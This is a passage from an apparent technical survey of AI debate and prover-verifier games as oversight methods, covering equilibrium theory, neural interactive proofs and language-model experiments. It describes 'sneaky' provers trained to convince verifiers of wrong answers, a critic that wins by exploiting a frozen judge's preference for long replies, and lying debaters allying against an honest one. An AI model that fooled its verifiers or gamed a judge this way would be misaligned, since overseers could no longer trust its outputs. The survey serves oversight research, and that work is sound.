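The prover stays silent in the second case because of how Anil and colleagues score it. Its loss is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the verifier gives to yes. Suppose yes and no are equally likely and the verifier has only the prover's message to go on. If the message reveals nothing, *q* is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If messages make the verifier 90 per cent sure of yes half the time and 10 per cent sure the other half, the losses are 0.11 and 2.30, an average of 1.20. Any information the messages reveal raises the prover's average loss. If the prover's payoff were *q*, the average would be 0.5 with or without that information, and the prover would have no reason to prefer silence.

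Anil and colleagues also trained small networks. In one task, the verifier decides whether an image contains a blue plus sign, but it can process only part of the image, and the prover suggests where to look. High accuracy during training proves little, because the verifier may have learned to spot some feature of the prover's messages that happens to accompany wrong claims, so they froze the verifier and either kept training the prover or optimised its messages directly. The frozen verifier still rejected at least 99 per cent of false claims. A verifier trained with a prover that shared its goal accepted every false claim. The paper labels these figures precision in its tables but specificity in the captions, and only specificity is consistent with the perfect recall in the same tables.

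The same test would work for a debate judge. A developer can freeze the judge, train fresh debaters against it, and check whether its accuracy on labelled questions holds up. As with a frozen debater, a judge that passes could still fail against stronger opponents.

### Neural Interactive Proofs

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) put debate and prover-verifier games into one framework. The verifier can't solve the problem alone but any prover could, and their goals don't fully coincide. The protocols differ in how many provers there are and how they communicate with the verifier.

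| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Problems an ideal version could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One message to the verifier | NP: a short proof exists and is quick to check |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | Two | One message to the verifier | MA: like NP, but the checker may use chance |
| Debate | Two, opposed | Many turns | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof (nip) | One | Many turns, with questions from the verifier | PSPACE |
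| Multi-prover version (mnip) | Two, with the same goal | Many turns, in separate conversations | NEXP: proofs may be exponentially long |

They also add versions of the last two in which the verifier learns nothing except the answer.

Hammond and Adam-Day prove that verifier-first equilibria in Anil and colleagues' game match reliable ways of checking only under narrow limits on the players' strategies. Without those limits, a verifier-first equilibrium may be unreliable, and a reliable way of checking may not be an equilibrium. Their own protocol, nip, restores the match by having the verifier minimise its error on the worst question instead of its average error. A proof system is then valid if and only if it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium.

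The change matters because a verifier can score well on average while failing badly on a few questions. Suppose 1 per cent of claims are frauds of a particular kind and the rest are true, and the only check that catches the frauds also rejects 2 per cent of the true claims. A verifier trained for average accuracy drops the check, and those frauds succeed every time.

This theorem is hard to put into practice. Nobody can measure the worst error over all possible questions, so Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding an adversary that searches for difficult ones. The verifier must also act as the leader. In the method they describe, the prover learns much faster than the verifier, and each verifier update includes a term for how the prover will respond. If training starts close enough to a local equilibrium, it converges there with high probability. Computing the response term exactly requires inverting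 a matrix with a row for each of the prover's parameters, which is impractical for a large network.

The experiments leave these methods out, so they compare the protocols but don't test the theorem. In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two networks of about ten points each have the same structure. Only nip helped, and it made the verifier almost perfect. With nip, the verifier can pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. It can't do this in a protocol where it never speaks. The debate judge could have asked the same question, but this was harder to learn with two provers.

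In the second experiment, GPT-4o models tried to convince a GPT-4o-mini verifier that a program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of seven characters. After eight rounds of training, all protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The nip and mnip protocols gained the most, about 11 per cent. The debate judge rejected too many correct programs, partly because training kept only transcripts in which the verifier had guessed correctly, which reinforced an early tendency to reject. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true answers, the worst-case results of every protocol improved, and debate did particularly well. Some of debate's apparent weakness therefore came from how they had trained the judge.

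### Training in turns

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large prover from the GPT-4 family and a much smaller verifier on school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round had two stages.

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture of solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
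2. The prover learns to convince this verifier. Its prompt asks it at random to be "helpful", which means convincing and correct, or "sneaky", which means convincing and wrong.

At the start of the next round, both models return to their original weights. Only the verifier's training data changes, because it now includes solutions from the latest prover.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that verifier-first equilibria correspond to reliable checking, but the proof assumes a prover that can use any deterministic strategy, and they acknowledge that language models don't meet this assumption. Although the verifier trains first in each round, it isn't a leader in the game-theoretic sense, because it learns to respond to past provers without accounting for how the next one will respond to it. The earlier guarantee about learning in zero-sum games doesn't apply, because the verifier and the helpful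 prover partly share a goal.

The verifiers became harder to fool. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, and so did new sneaky provers that had no helpful role. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training compute resisted every such attack after the first round, at least within 8,000 training steps. People with 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work. The prover was less accurate than one trained only to be correct, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

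*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this loss by separating solving from explaining. Kim and Lee first train a solver to be correct and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier can check, and loses reward if it changes the answer. They prove that the verifier-first equilibria are exactly those in which the translator keeps every answer and the verifier judges correctly. On a set of school mathematics problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right, the translator 56.9 per cent, and a prover trained in the ordinary way 22.3 per cent. They didn't test whether people found the solutions easier to check, and they note that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its solution.

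Debate developers could separate the tasks in a similar way, but all these methods need questions with known answers. A judge trained on those questions may not be reliable on questions nobody can answer. Training the judge to match human verdicts avoids the need for known answers, but it then also learns people's mistakes, and those mistakes shape the payoffs in the debaters' zero-sum game.

### One network as judge and debater

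A developer might save memory by using a single network for both debaters and the judge. Because the payoffs are zero-sum, the debaters' rewards cancel and create no overall pressure to make the judge more lenient. The remaining danger is that practising a misleading argument also changes the weights the judge uses to evaluate it.

The debaters would also know the judge's weaknesses. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust over the rounds. They suspect that a prover so similar to its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. They also suggest that sharing weights between the helpful and sneaky provers may be one reason the helpful prover became less accurate at the end of each round, when the sneaky prover was learning to give wrong answers.

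Sharing weights with the judge also undermines the equilibrium theorems. The four inequalities compare a debater's payoffs from two strategies under the same judge. If changing the debater's strategy also changes the judge, the comparison no longer describes a choice the debater has. Using a frozen copy of the network as the judge fixes this for as long as the copy stays frozen. The debaters then play a zero-sum game with a definite value, but they still know the judge's weaknesses.

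### A judge that changes slowly

A judge that keeps learning can be treated as fixed if it changes slowly enough. Suppose each update changes its chance of ruling for either debater by at most *δ* in any debate. Payoffs then change by at most 2*δ*. By the earlier bound on small payoff changes, debaters who were at equilibrium before the update are now at an approximate equilibrium with slack 4*δ*, and the value of their game has moved by at most 2*δ*. If *δ* is one percentage point, the slack is 0.04. If the debaters' training closes this gap between updates, they stay close to equilibrium throughout.

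A judge that learns slowly can also help the debaters reach the accurate outcome in the coin game. Suppose the judge looks for photographs half the time, looking lowers its payoff by 0.05, and the debaters initially show only 2 per cent of their photographs. Looking isn't yet worthwhile, so a judge that learns quickly stops, and the debaters then have no reason to show more. If the judge learns slowly, showing a photograph still benefits a debater, so the debaters soon show more than 10 per cent, and looking becomes worthwhile. But slow learning alone can't help a judge that never looks, because the debaters have no reason to start showing photographs. The judge would have to take into account how they would respond, as Hammond and Adam-Day's extra term does.

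Freezing the judge throughout training is the simplest way to keep the zero-sum theorems, but the debaters then reach an equilibrium of a game that includes all the judge's flaws. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a solver and a critic against a weaker, frozen judge. Without a word limit, the critic's replies grew long and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length and long replies were therefore a good strategy in that game. In a separate test, a critic trained with the true answers learned to judge solutions accurately, but was slow to learn to persuade the frozen judge of the truth. A developer with labelled questions could therefore have trained a more accurate judge, but replacing the judge would have started a new game.

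Some researchers want checkers that stay reliable whatever the prover does. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), *Self-Proving Models* trains a prover to satisfy a checker with hand-written rules, which no prover should be able to fool. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies how to learn a checker for individual reasoning steps, with guarantees meant to hold whether the steps come from a fixed model, a model still in training, or an adversary. A learned judge with such a guarantee would not need to commit first or change slowly, but the guarantee covers only the checking of steps, and many disputes in ordinary language have no steps that a checker could test.

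Even a fixed judge can be hard for the debaters to learn. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that earlier theory mostly assumes the debaters know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters know only that the judge belongs to a given set, and after each debate they see the verdict but never the true answer. In some cases, opposed debaters can't learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

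Judging errors make learning much harder. For every number *d* above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that cooperating debaters can learn with *d* mistakes if the judge is consistent, but on which they make on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge gets *k* debates wrong. If *d* is 20 and *k* is 50, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. A learner who sees the answers, 50 of them wrong, would make about 50 mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. A judge that changes during training also gives verdicts that conflict with its later ones, which may mislead debaters in the same way.

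These results favour cooperation less than they seem to. The cooperating debaters in the model aim to make as few mistakes as possible, but nobody observes those mistakes during learning, so a developer couldn't directly reward the debaters for avoiding them.

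## Three or more debaters

A developer might add a third debater, hoping it will notice flaws the other two miss. The three payoffs can still add up to zero, but this no longer determines each debater's equilibrium payoff. The two-player proof relies on the second debater's best reply also minimizing the first's payoff. With three players, the second debater can gain at the third's expense instead, so its best reply may not lower the first's payoff.

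### A third player who does nothing

John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern observed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) that adding one player turns any game into a zero-sum game. The extra player has no choices, and its payoff is whatever the other players lose in total. The other players' payoffs don't change, so neither do their best replies or their equilibria.

In one game, two debaters each engage with the other's flaws or gloss over them, and each loses 0.3 if either engages. With a passive third player, the payoffs are as follows.

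| | First debater | Second debater | Passive player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both engage** | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| **Only the first engages** | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| **Only the second engages** | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| **Neither engages** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to zero, but both engaging and neither engaging are still equilibria, and the passive player gets 0.6 in one and 0 in the other. A developer who put all the penalties into a common fund would therefore have a zero-sum game in which the two debaters could still settle on not engaging.

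ProofWiki's *Non-Zero-Sum Game as Zero-Sum Game* describes a version in which the extra player collects the total payoff from one of the other players. This doesn't make the game zero-sum, because a transfer between players doesn't change the total.

Every two-player game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, can be embedded in a three-player zero-sum game in this way. A theorem about all three-player zero-sum games therefore can't guarantee more than is true of all two-player games. Finding an equilibrium is also at least as hard in three-player zero-sum games as in two-player games generally. According to *On minmax theorems for multiplayer games*, the three-player zero-sum problem is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in a class of problems with no known fast method.

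### Two against one

When all three players can act, two can combine against the third. Colman, in *Multi-person cooperative games*, credits the sociologist Georg Simmel with noticing that a majority can outvote one member in a group of three but not in a pair.

Suppose debaters A, B and C each pick one of the others to criticise. If two of them pick the same debater, that debater loses 2 and the two critics gain 1 each. Otherwise everyone gets 0.

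| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B both criticise C** | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| **A and C both criticise B** | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| **B and C both criticise A** | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| **Each criticises a different debater** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose A and B criticise C, while C tosses a coin to decide which of them to criticise. C loses 2 whatever it does, and A and B get +1 each. If A criticised B instead, A would get +1 when C also criticised B and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5, so A does better to keep criticising C. The same is true for B. This is therefore an equilibrium, and since the rules treat all three debaters alike, there are similar equilibria with A or B as the target.

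Criticising in a circle isn't an equilibrium. If A criticises B, B criticises C and C criticises A, everyone gets 0, but A could get +1 by criticising C instead. Choosing whom to criticise at random is an equilibrium. If B and C each toss a coin, A's four equally likely payoffs are −2, 0, +1 and +1 whichever debater it criticises. These average to 0, so A can't gain by changing its choice.

A debater's payoff can thus be −2, 0 or +1 depending on the equilibrium, and no strategy guarantees more than −2. The debaters also cannot swap strategies between equilibria. For example, if each plays its strategy from a different alliance, they form the circle: A criticises B, as when allied with C; B criticises C, as when allied with A; and C criticises A, as when allied with B.

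Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games with three or more players was about such coalitions. Nash assumed in 1951 that each player acts independently, without collaborating, but the alliances here survive under his assumption too. They can also start without any agreement. If A happens to criticise C in 60 per cent of debates and C still chooses at random, B's expected payoff is 0.2 from criticising C and 0.1 from criticising A, so B gains by joining in.

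Nothing in these rules depends on who is telling the truth, so C may be the honest one. A careful judge helps only partly. Suppose A and B are lying and C is honest. True criticisms always convince the judge, false ones convince it with probability *q*, and a criticism counts only if it convinces. If A and B both criticise C, each gets *q*² on average. If A criticises B instead, it gets 0.5 on average when C chooses its target at random. The liars' alliance is therefore an equilibrium whenever *q*² is at least 0.5, which means *q* is at least about 0.71. C can break the alliance by announcing that it will criticise B, because A is then certain to get +1 by joining in, but this means that A shares the win despite lying.

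Fixing the teams in advance doesn't restore a single value. Suppose A and B form a team, and C's payoff is the negative of their total. A and B each choose one of two lines of argument. They score 2 each if both choose the first, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Both ways of matching are equilibria, with different payoffs. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) studies similar team games and finds that their equilibria correspond exactly to the KKT points of a minmax problem, which pass the first-order tests for an optimum but aren't necessarily optima. The paper also proves that finding these points is hard. If a single system wrote the arguments for both A and B, it could choose them jointly, and the game would again have two players and one value.

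### Many two-player contests added together

Some games with many players keep part of the two-player theory. Suppose several debaters each write one case, the judge compares the cases two at a time, and each debater's payoff is the sum of its results. Cai and colleagues call this kind of game a polymatrix game. Each linked pair of players plays a two-player game, and each player must use the same strategy in all its games. The criticism game doesn't have this structure, because C loses nothing when one debater criticises it but loses 2 when both do. No sum of separate results against A and B can produce those losses.

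Cai and colleagues examine which properties of two-player zero-sum games still hold in polymatrix games whose payoffs add up to zero over all the players.

| Property | Two players | Zero-sum polymatrix game |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming finds an equilibrium | Yes | Yes |
| The set of equilibria is convex | Yes | Yes |
| Players' average strategies under a shared signal form an equilibrium | Yes | Yes |
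| Average strategies of low-regret learners approach equilibrium | Yes | Yes |
| A player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium | Yes | No |
| Equilibrium strategies are those with the best guaranteed payoff | Yes | No |
| Players can swap strategies between equilibria | Yes | No |

For any set of strategies, let *wᵢ* be the most that player *i* could get by replying to the others. Each *wᵢ* is at least the player's actual payoff, and the actual payoffs add up to zero, so the *wᵢ* add up to at least zero. Their sum is zero only if everyone is already playing a best reply, so the equilibria are the strategies that minimize it. Because payoffs are sums over pairs, this minimization is a linear program.

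A similar sum explains why players gain nothing from shared signals. In a polymatrix game, a player who ignores the signal and commits to one plan gets a payoff that depends only on how often each opponent uses each plan, not on how the opponents' choices coincide. At a coarse correlated equilibrium, therefore, no plan earns a player more against the others' average strategies than the player already gets with the signal. Payoffs sum to zero with or without the signal, so when everyone plays their average strategy, each player must get the same payoff as with the signal. Since no plan earns more than that, the average strategies form an equilibrium.

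The criticism game lacks this protection. Suppose a signal picks one of two alliances with equal probability, either A and B against C or A and C against B, and the victim criticises one of the other two at random. A gets +1 every time, while B and C each lose 0.5 on average. If all three then play their average strategies without the signal, B expects −0.25 from always criticising C and −0.5 from always criticising A. B would therefore do better by always criticising C than by mixing the two, so the average strategies aren't an equilibrium.

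Cai and colleagues show with a three-player version of matching pennies that payoffs can differ between equilibria. Player *a* can only show heads, while players *b* and *c* can show heads or tails. Player *a* wins 1 from *b* if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Player *b* plays the same game against *c*, winning if their coins match. In one equilibrium, *b* shows tails and *c* shows heads, with payoffs of −1, 0 and +1 for *a*, *b* and *c*. In another, *b* tosses its coin, *c* shows heads, and everyone gets 0. When *c* shows heads, *b* gets 0 whichever side it shows, and its choice only determines which of the other two gains a point and which loses one.

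The problem arises because *b* must use the same strategy in both contests, though tails is best against *a* and a coin toss is safest against *c*. Player *c* could guarantee itself 0 by tossing its coin, but it doesn't do so in any equilibrium. If it did, *b* would show tails to beat *a*, and *c* would then do better by showing heads.

Combining strategies from different equilibria may not give an equilibrium, even when the equilibria have the same payoffs. Suppose *a* wants to match *b*, *b* wants to match *c*, and *c* wants to match *a*, with each pair playing for 1 as before. All three showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is all three showing tails, with a payoff of 0 for everyone in both. If *a* shows tails while the others show heads, the result is not an equilibrium, because *c* loses 2 and could win 2 by switching to tails.

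A debate tournament can avoid some of these failures if every contest is the same symmetric game, in which both debaters have the same options and each can guarantee a draw. A debater who plays an optimal strategy of that game gets at least 0 against every opponent, even if the opponents collude. Everyone therefore gets at least 0 at equilibrium, and since the payoffs add up to zero, everyone gets exactly 0.

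The honesty margin carries over. Suppose some optimal strategy wins by at least *m* > 0 against every plan that defends a wrong answer. If the other debaters lie with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂, …, a debater who switches to that strategy gets at least *m*(*q*₁ + *q*₂ + …). At equilibrium, switching can't get a debater more than 0, so nobody lies.

Without a margin, a debater can lie more often at equilibrium in a tournament than in a single debate. In the earlier game, where each debater is honest (H), lies (L), or tells the truth while checking for lies (C), C beats L but loses 0.2 to H, and no debater lies more than one time in six at equilibrium. Now suppose seven debaters all debate each other, with one always playing L and the other six always playing H. If one of the six switched to C, it would win 1 from the liar and lose 0.2 to each of the other five, for a total of 0. No debater gains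 by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium in which one debater lies in every debate.

The pairwise contests needn't be zero-sum individually. In an example from Cai and colleagues, several evaders each pick an exit, and inspectors each check one exit in their own area. An evader wins 1 by escaping, and otherwise the inspector who catches the evader wins 1. The total payoff always equals the number of evaders, although an inspector and an evader who don't meet may both get 0 from their contest. Cai and colleagues prove that any zero-sum polymatrix game can be rewritten, without changing anyone's payoff, so that each pair's payoffs add up to a constant. They also give a fast test for whether a polymatrix game has a constant total payoff.

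### Competition among AIs with different goals

Another approach replaces the zero-sum rule with a requirement that the AIs' goals balance out. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who knows how several AIs behave and questions them before choosing an action. Each AI is committed to a fixed way of conversing, as a deployed model with frozen weights is. Its payoff depends on the user's action and the true state of the world, so it wants to influence what the user does, whereas a debater wants the judge to pick it.

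The condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs comes close to the user's. Write *Uᵢ*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of AI *i* when the user takes action *a* in state *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the user's payoff. There must be non-negative weights *wᵢ* that add up to 1, and a constant *k*, such that for every action and state

|Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*, *s*) + *k* − *u*(*a*, *s*)| ≤ ε.

The weighted averages of the AIs' payoffs form their convex hull, so the user's payoffs must lie within ε of that hull, up to a constant.

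In their example, a doctor consults several medical AIs. Each wants the best treatment but also favours one company's drugs. Suppose there are three AIs, each favouring a different company and overrating that company's drug by 0.3. Their average then overrates every drug by 0.1, and the constant removes this, so ε is 0. A bias that all the AIs share doesn't cancel. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, the average overrates every drug by 0.1 but doesn't overrate prescribing nothing, so the best constant leaves ε at 0.05.

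Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium among the AIs, the user does at most 2ε worse than with one perfectly aligned AI. For the doctor who can prescribe nothing, the loss is at most 0.1. They prove this by considering what would happen if one AI began to converse exactly as an aligned AI would.

1. Suppose the result would be the same whichever AI did this. That holds if an aligned AI could teach the user the best action, for instance by revealing everything it knows.
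2. At equilibrium, no AI gains by doing it. So each AI's payoff is at least what it would be under the aligned result.
3. Multiplying these inequalities by the weights and adding them shows that the weighted average is also at least as high as under the aligned result.
4. The weighted average is within ε of the user's payoff, up to the constant, in both situations. So the user's payoff is at most 2ε lower than under the aligned result.

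Like the four inequalities for two-player games, this covers all equilibria at once. It doesn't make the equilibria interchangeable or give the AIs equal payoffs in them.

The assumption in step 1 is strong, and Collina and colleagues offer two ways to weaken it. In the first, the user honestly reports its estimate of each action's value throughout the conversation, then chooses better actions more often than worse ones, as in a quantal response equilibrium. The guarantee still holds approximately if the user's and the AIs' information overlap in a suitable way, but the bound is very loose. For example, with four actions, a response parameter of 20 and a 1 per cent chance that the conversation fails to settle, it would take more than 10²⁶ rounds to limit the loss from unfinished conversation to 0.1.

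In the other, the user tests all the AIs and then talks only to the best one. The 2ε guarantee then needs no further assumption, because the user always picks an AI that behaves as an aligned one would.

This version also resists the kind of alliance that defeats an honest debater in the criticism game. Suppose ε is 0, every weight is positive, and some AIs form an alliance to steer the user away from the aligned result. The user does worse, so the weighted average of the AIs' payoffs falls, and at least one AI must lose. If that AI is in the alliance, it had no reason to join. If it is outside, it can behave as an aligned AI would and the user will switch to it, a move C doesn't have against A and B in the criticism game.

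Ordinary debate doesn't meet the condition, however. Suppose one debater always wants the verdict "yes" and the other always wants "no", whatever the truth. Then no weighted average of their payoffs depends on the truth. If the user gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the user's payoff differs from any such average by at least 0.5 in some cases. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of 1, the most the user can lose. Competition among AIs helps here only if their goals already include some concern for the user's interests.

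Collina and colleagues used three datasets to test whether real AIs come close to meeting the condition. For each dataset, they fitted the best weighted average on some of the data and checked it on the rest.

- For 1,000 moral scenarios, they let one language model with a fixed prompt stand in for the user, and 100 rephrasings of that prompt stand in for the AIs. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single AI.
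- For film ratings, the user's payoffs were average human ratings, and the AIs were again 100 variations of a prompt. The error fell by about 71 per cent.
- For opinion surveys, they compared individual respondents with nine language models. Weighted combinations again matched people's answers better than any single model did.

These tests measure average error, while the theorem needs the error to be small for every action and state, so a halved average is weak evidence about ε. On the film ratings, a plain average of the AIs did worse than the best single AI, which suggests that the AIs shared many of their errors. Collina and colleagues prove that a plain average comes close to the user's payoffs if each AI's errors are independent and average out to zero, but with ten actions, ten states, ε at 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 1,660 AIs.

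Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with five or six AIs and a user who picks the best one. The user never did worse than the theorem allows, and in a few cases did exactly as badly as it allows. Adding a second AI usually improved the user's result a lot. In these games the user knew exactly how each AI would behave and drew the right conclusions. The researchers list this as a limit of their analysis, along with the assumption that the AIs find an equilibrium at all. The theorem also depends on the AIs being unable to change their behaviour after deployment, and the researchers expect that systems which remember and adapt will need a different model.

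## Experiments with language models

The theorems describe the equilibrium, but they don't establish that trained models reach it. An experiment can test this only if it uses payoffs that the theorems cover and measures how much each debater could still gain by changing its strategy. Most debate experiments instead measure how often the judge is right. This doesn't show whether the debaters are at equilibrium, because a judge can often be right when they are far from it and can be wrong every time when they have reached it.

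### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits instead of language. Two debaters played a zero-sum game to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. Irving and colleagues point out that revealing parts of a hidden image only works if a debater can't lie about them. The result supports their claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but only for one judge and one kind of evidence. It doesn't show whether either debater could have played better.

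*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds on the theory of low-regret learning, in which the average strategies of two learners approach optimal play. A debater's options are all the statements it could make, and their number *N* is enormous. A fast learner that can only look up the best reply to its opponent's past play may have regret of about √*N*. If it adds random noise to the payoffs before looking up the best reply, its total regret over *T* rounds grows only like √(*T* ln *N*). For statements of 1,000 binary digits, √*N* is about 10¹⁵⁰ but ln *N* is only 693. Ignoring constant factors, the noisy learner's average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds.

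In the experiment, GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, and only the debaters could read the passage. After each round, the judge gave the two answers probabilities that added up to one, which made the game equivalent to a zero-sum game. To imitate the noise in their theorem, Chen and colleagues added random errors to the scores that each debater saw and had the debaters sample their words instead of always choosing the most likely ones. The errors were independent, so the scores the two debaters saw added up to one only on average.

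With both kinds of noise, the judge picked the correct answer more often than without noise (*p* = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, because Chen and colleagues compared three noisy versions with the original, and the usual correction for three comparisons would require a *p* below 0.017. The models did not learn from one debate to the next, and the researchers did not measure regret. The experiment therefore tests whether noise helps debaters inform a judge, but not whether it brings them closer to an equilibrium.

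Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters using self-play. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list their work among the studies in which debate made judges more accurate when the debaters knew more than the judge. They add that the benefit had not yet appeared where the debaters had little or no such advantage. Self-play can make debaters more useful to a judge long before either runs out of ways to improve, so gains in judge accuracy don't show that the debaters reached an equilibrium.

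### A prover and an estimator that barely moved

Prover-estimator debate has a theorem about its equilibrium, so training models to play it looks like a direct test of that theorem. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they describe as the first attempt. Their debates also used questions from QuALITY, and each began with the claim that a given answer was correct. As in the original protocol, the prover broke claims into subclaims, and the estimator, which could read the passage, gave each subclaim a probability of being true. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. It checked the final claim several times, and the majority verdict was used.

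Both players began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about 1 billion parameters. Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Training lasted up to 100 iterations for the smallest model. The estimator learned in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, so the prover had at most 20 updates.

The theorem assumes that the estimator's reward is the negative of the prover's. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator to be well calibrated, using the Brier score, (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is the estimated probability and *y* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. They rewarded the prover for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for breakdowns that led to correct final answers, and added a KL penalty. The game was not zero-sum, because the estimator's Brier score could worsen without an equal gain for the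 prover, and rewarding the prover for a correct answer did not reduce the estimator's reward.

Replacing the estimator's zero-sum reward with calibration training can favour the wrong kind of error, even though the theory calls for an estimator that reports honest probabilities. Suppose a claim has ten subclaims, and the estimator can either be off by 0.1 on all ten or be off by 0.3 on one and exactly right on the others. If the score covers all ten subclaims, the errors add an average of 0.01 to the Brier score in the first case and 0.009 in the second, so calibration training slightly favours the second. The prover can then pick the bad subclaim and exploit an error of 0.3 instead of 0.1. A reward equal to the negative of the prover's would instead favour being off by 0.1 everywhere.

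Neither player learned much in Guan and Hou's experiment. Before training, they ran debates on 300 held-out questions to see how much the scores varied by chance. The Brier score varied widely, and some apparently perfect scores came from debates in which the estimator failed to give a valid probability. With training, the estimator had fewer very bad scores but didn't steadily improve, and its accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its drift from the original model barely changed.

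The larger models did no better. The estimator's score still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The run with the 8-billion-parameter model took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory for 120 iterations. In a sample debate by the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't represent the original claim and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator answered close to 0.5 at every level.

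A prover that does not change during training has not reached an equilibrium, honest or dishonest. Guan and Hou acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. Yet their abstract describes agents that "converge to degenerate strategies" and either exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapse into uninformative equilibria. The prover's flat drift contradicts both descriptions.

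The negative rewards also suggest that play was far from equilibrium. Under the theorem's rules, a prover can always average at least zero by calling each estimate "about right" and tossing a coin in the final round, when it has to say "too high" or "too low". Guan and Hou's rewards follow different rules, so their prover may not have had this option. If it didn't, its reward can't be compared with the theorem's prediction.

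A strong KL penalty might also explain the flat drift. The prover could then be at an equilibrium of the penalised game, which would reveal little about the game without the penalty. The paper doesn't give the penalty's weight.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way gradient-based training works, and they call it "structural rather than artifacts of scale". The theory needs a calibrated estimator, a prover that can find and exploit the estimator's mistakes, and a reliable judge of the final claims. They argue that all three broke down and made one another worse. Incoherent subclaims made the judge's verdicts noisy, the estimator learned little from those verdicts, and the poor estimator gave the prover no clear training signal.

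This plausibly explains why these models didn't learn, but it doesn't rule out scale as the cause. Guan and Hou list limitations that could each produce the same result: small models, shallow debates, and no reward for breaking a claim down sensibly. They also say the results don't refute prover-estimator debate. They describe two baselines trained from the same model, one that answers directly and one that uses ordinary debate, but give no results for either. If the direct-answer model also failed to learn, the debate's incentives would not be the cause.

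Other adversarial training has clearly changed how language models behave. The provers trained by Kirchner and colleagues learned to fool their verifiers, and a critic that Kenton and colleagues trained against a frozen judge learned to win with long replies. Gradient-based training can therefore move a model towards the behaviour that an adversarial game rewards, at least with enough training and a clear enough signal.

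Guan and Hou propose experiments that could distinguish between the explanations. They would first check that the judge's verdicts are stable, then train the estimator alone until it is calibrated, and freeze it before the prover starts to learn. They would test arguments with hidden flaws only after these steps worked. A simpler test would be to freeze an estimator with known mistakes and train the prover against it. If the prover couldn't learn to exploit even a fixed estimator, the problem would lie in the training and not in the game's equilibrium.

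### Choosing the best of many samples

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, avoided the difficulties of training by using best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic argues that it is wrong, and in some versions the proposer replies. A weaker, fixed judge then answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. The proposer's payoff is the probability the judge gives to "yes", which the critic tries to minimize, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

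For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, at a cost of about $500. The researchers could then calculate the effect of different amounts of optimisation without drawing more samples. Best-of-10 picks the top solution in a pool of 50 with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 per cent, and best-of-20 picks it 33 per cent of the time. The researchers first computed the judge's average score for each solution when the critic chose the best of *m* critiques, and then let the proposer choose the best of *n* solutions by those scores. As *n* and *m* grow, this approaches exact backward induction, in which the proposer picks the solution that does best against its most damaging critique. This gives an equilibrium of a small game, limited to 50 solutions to one question.

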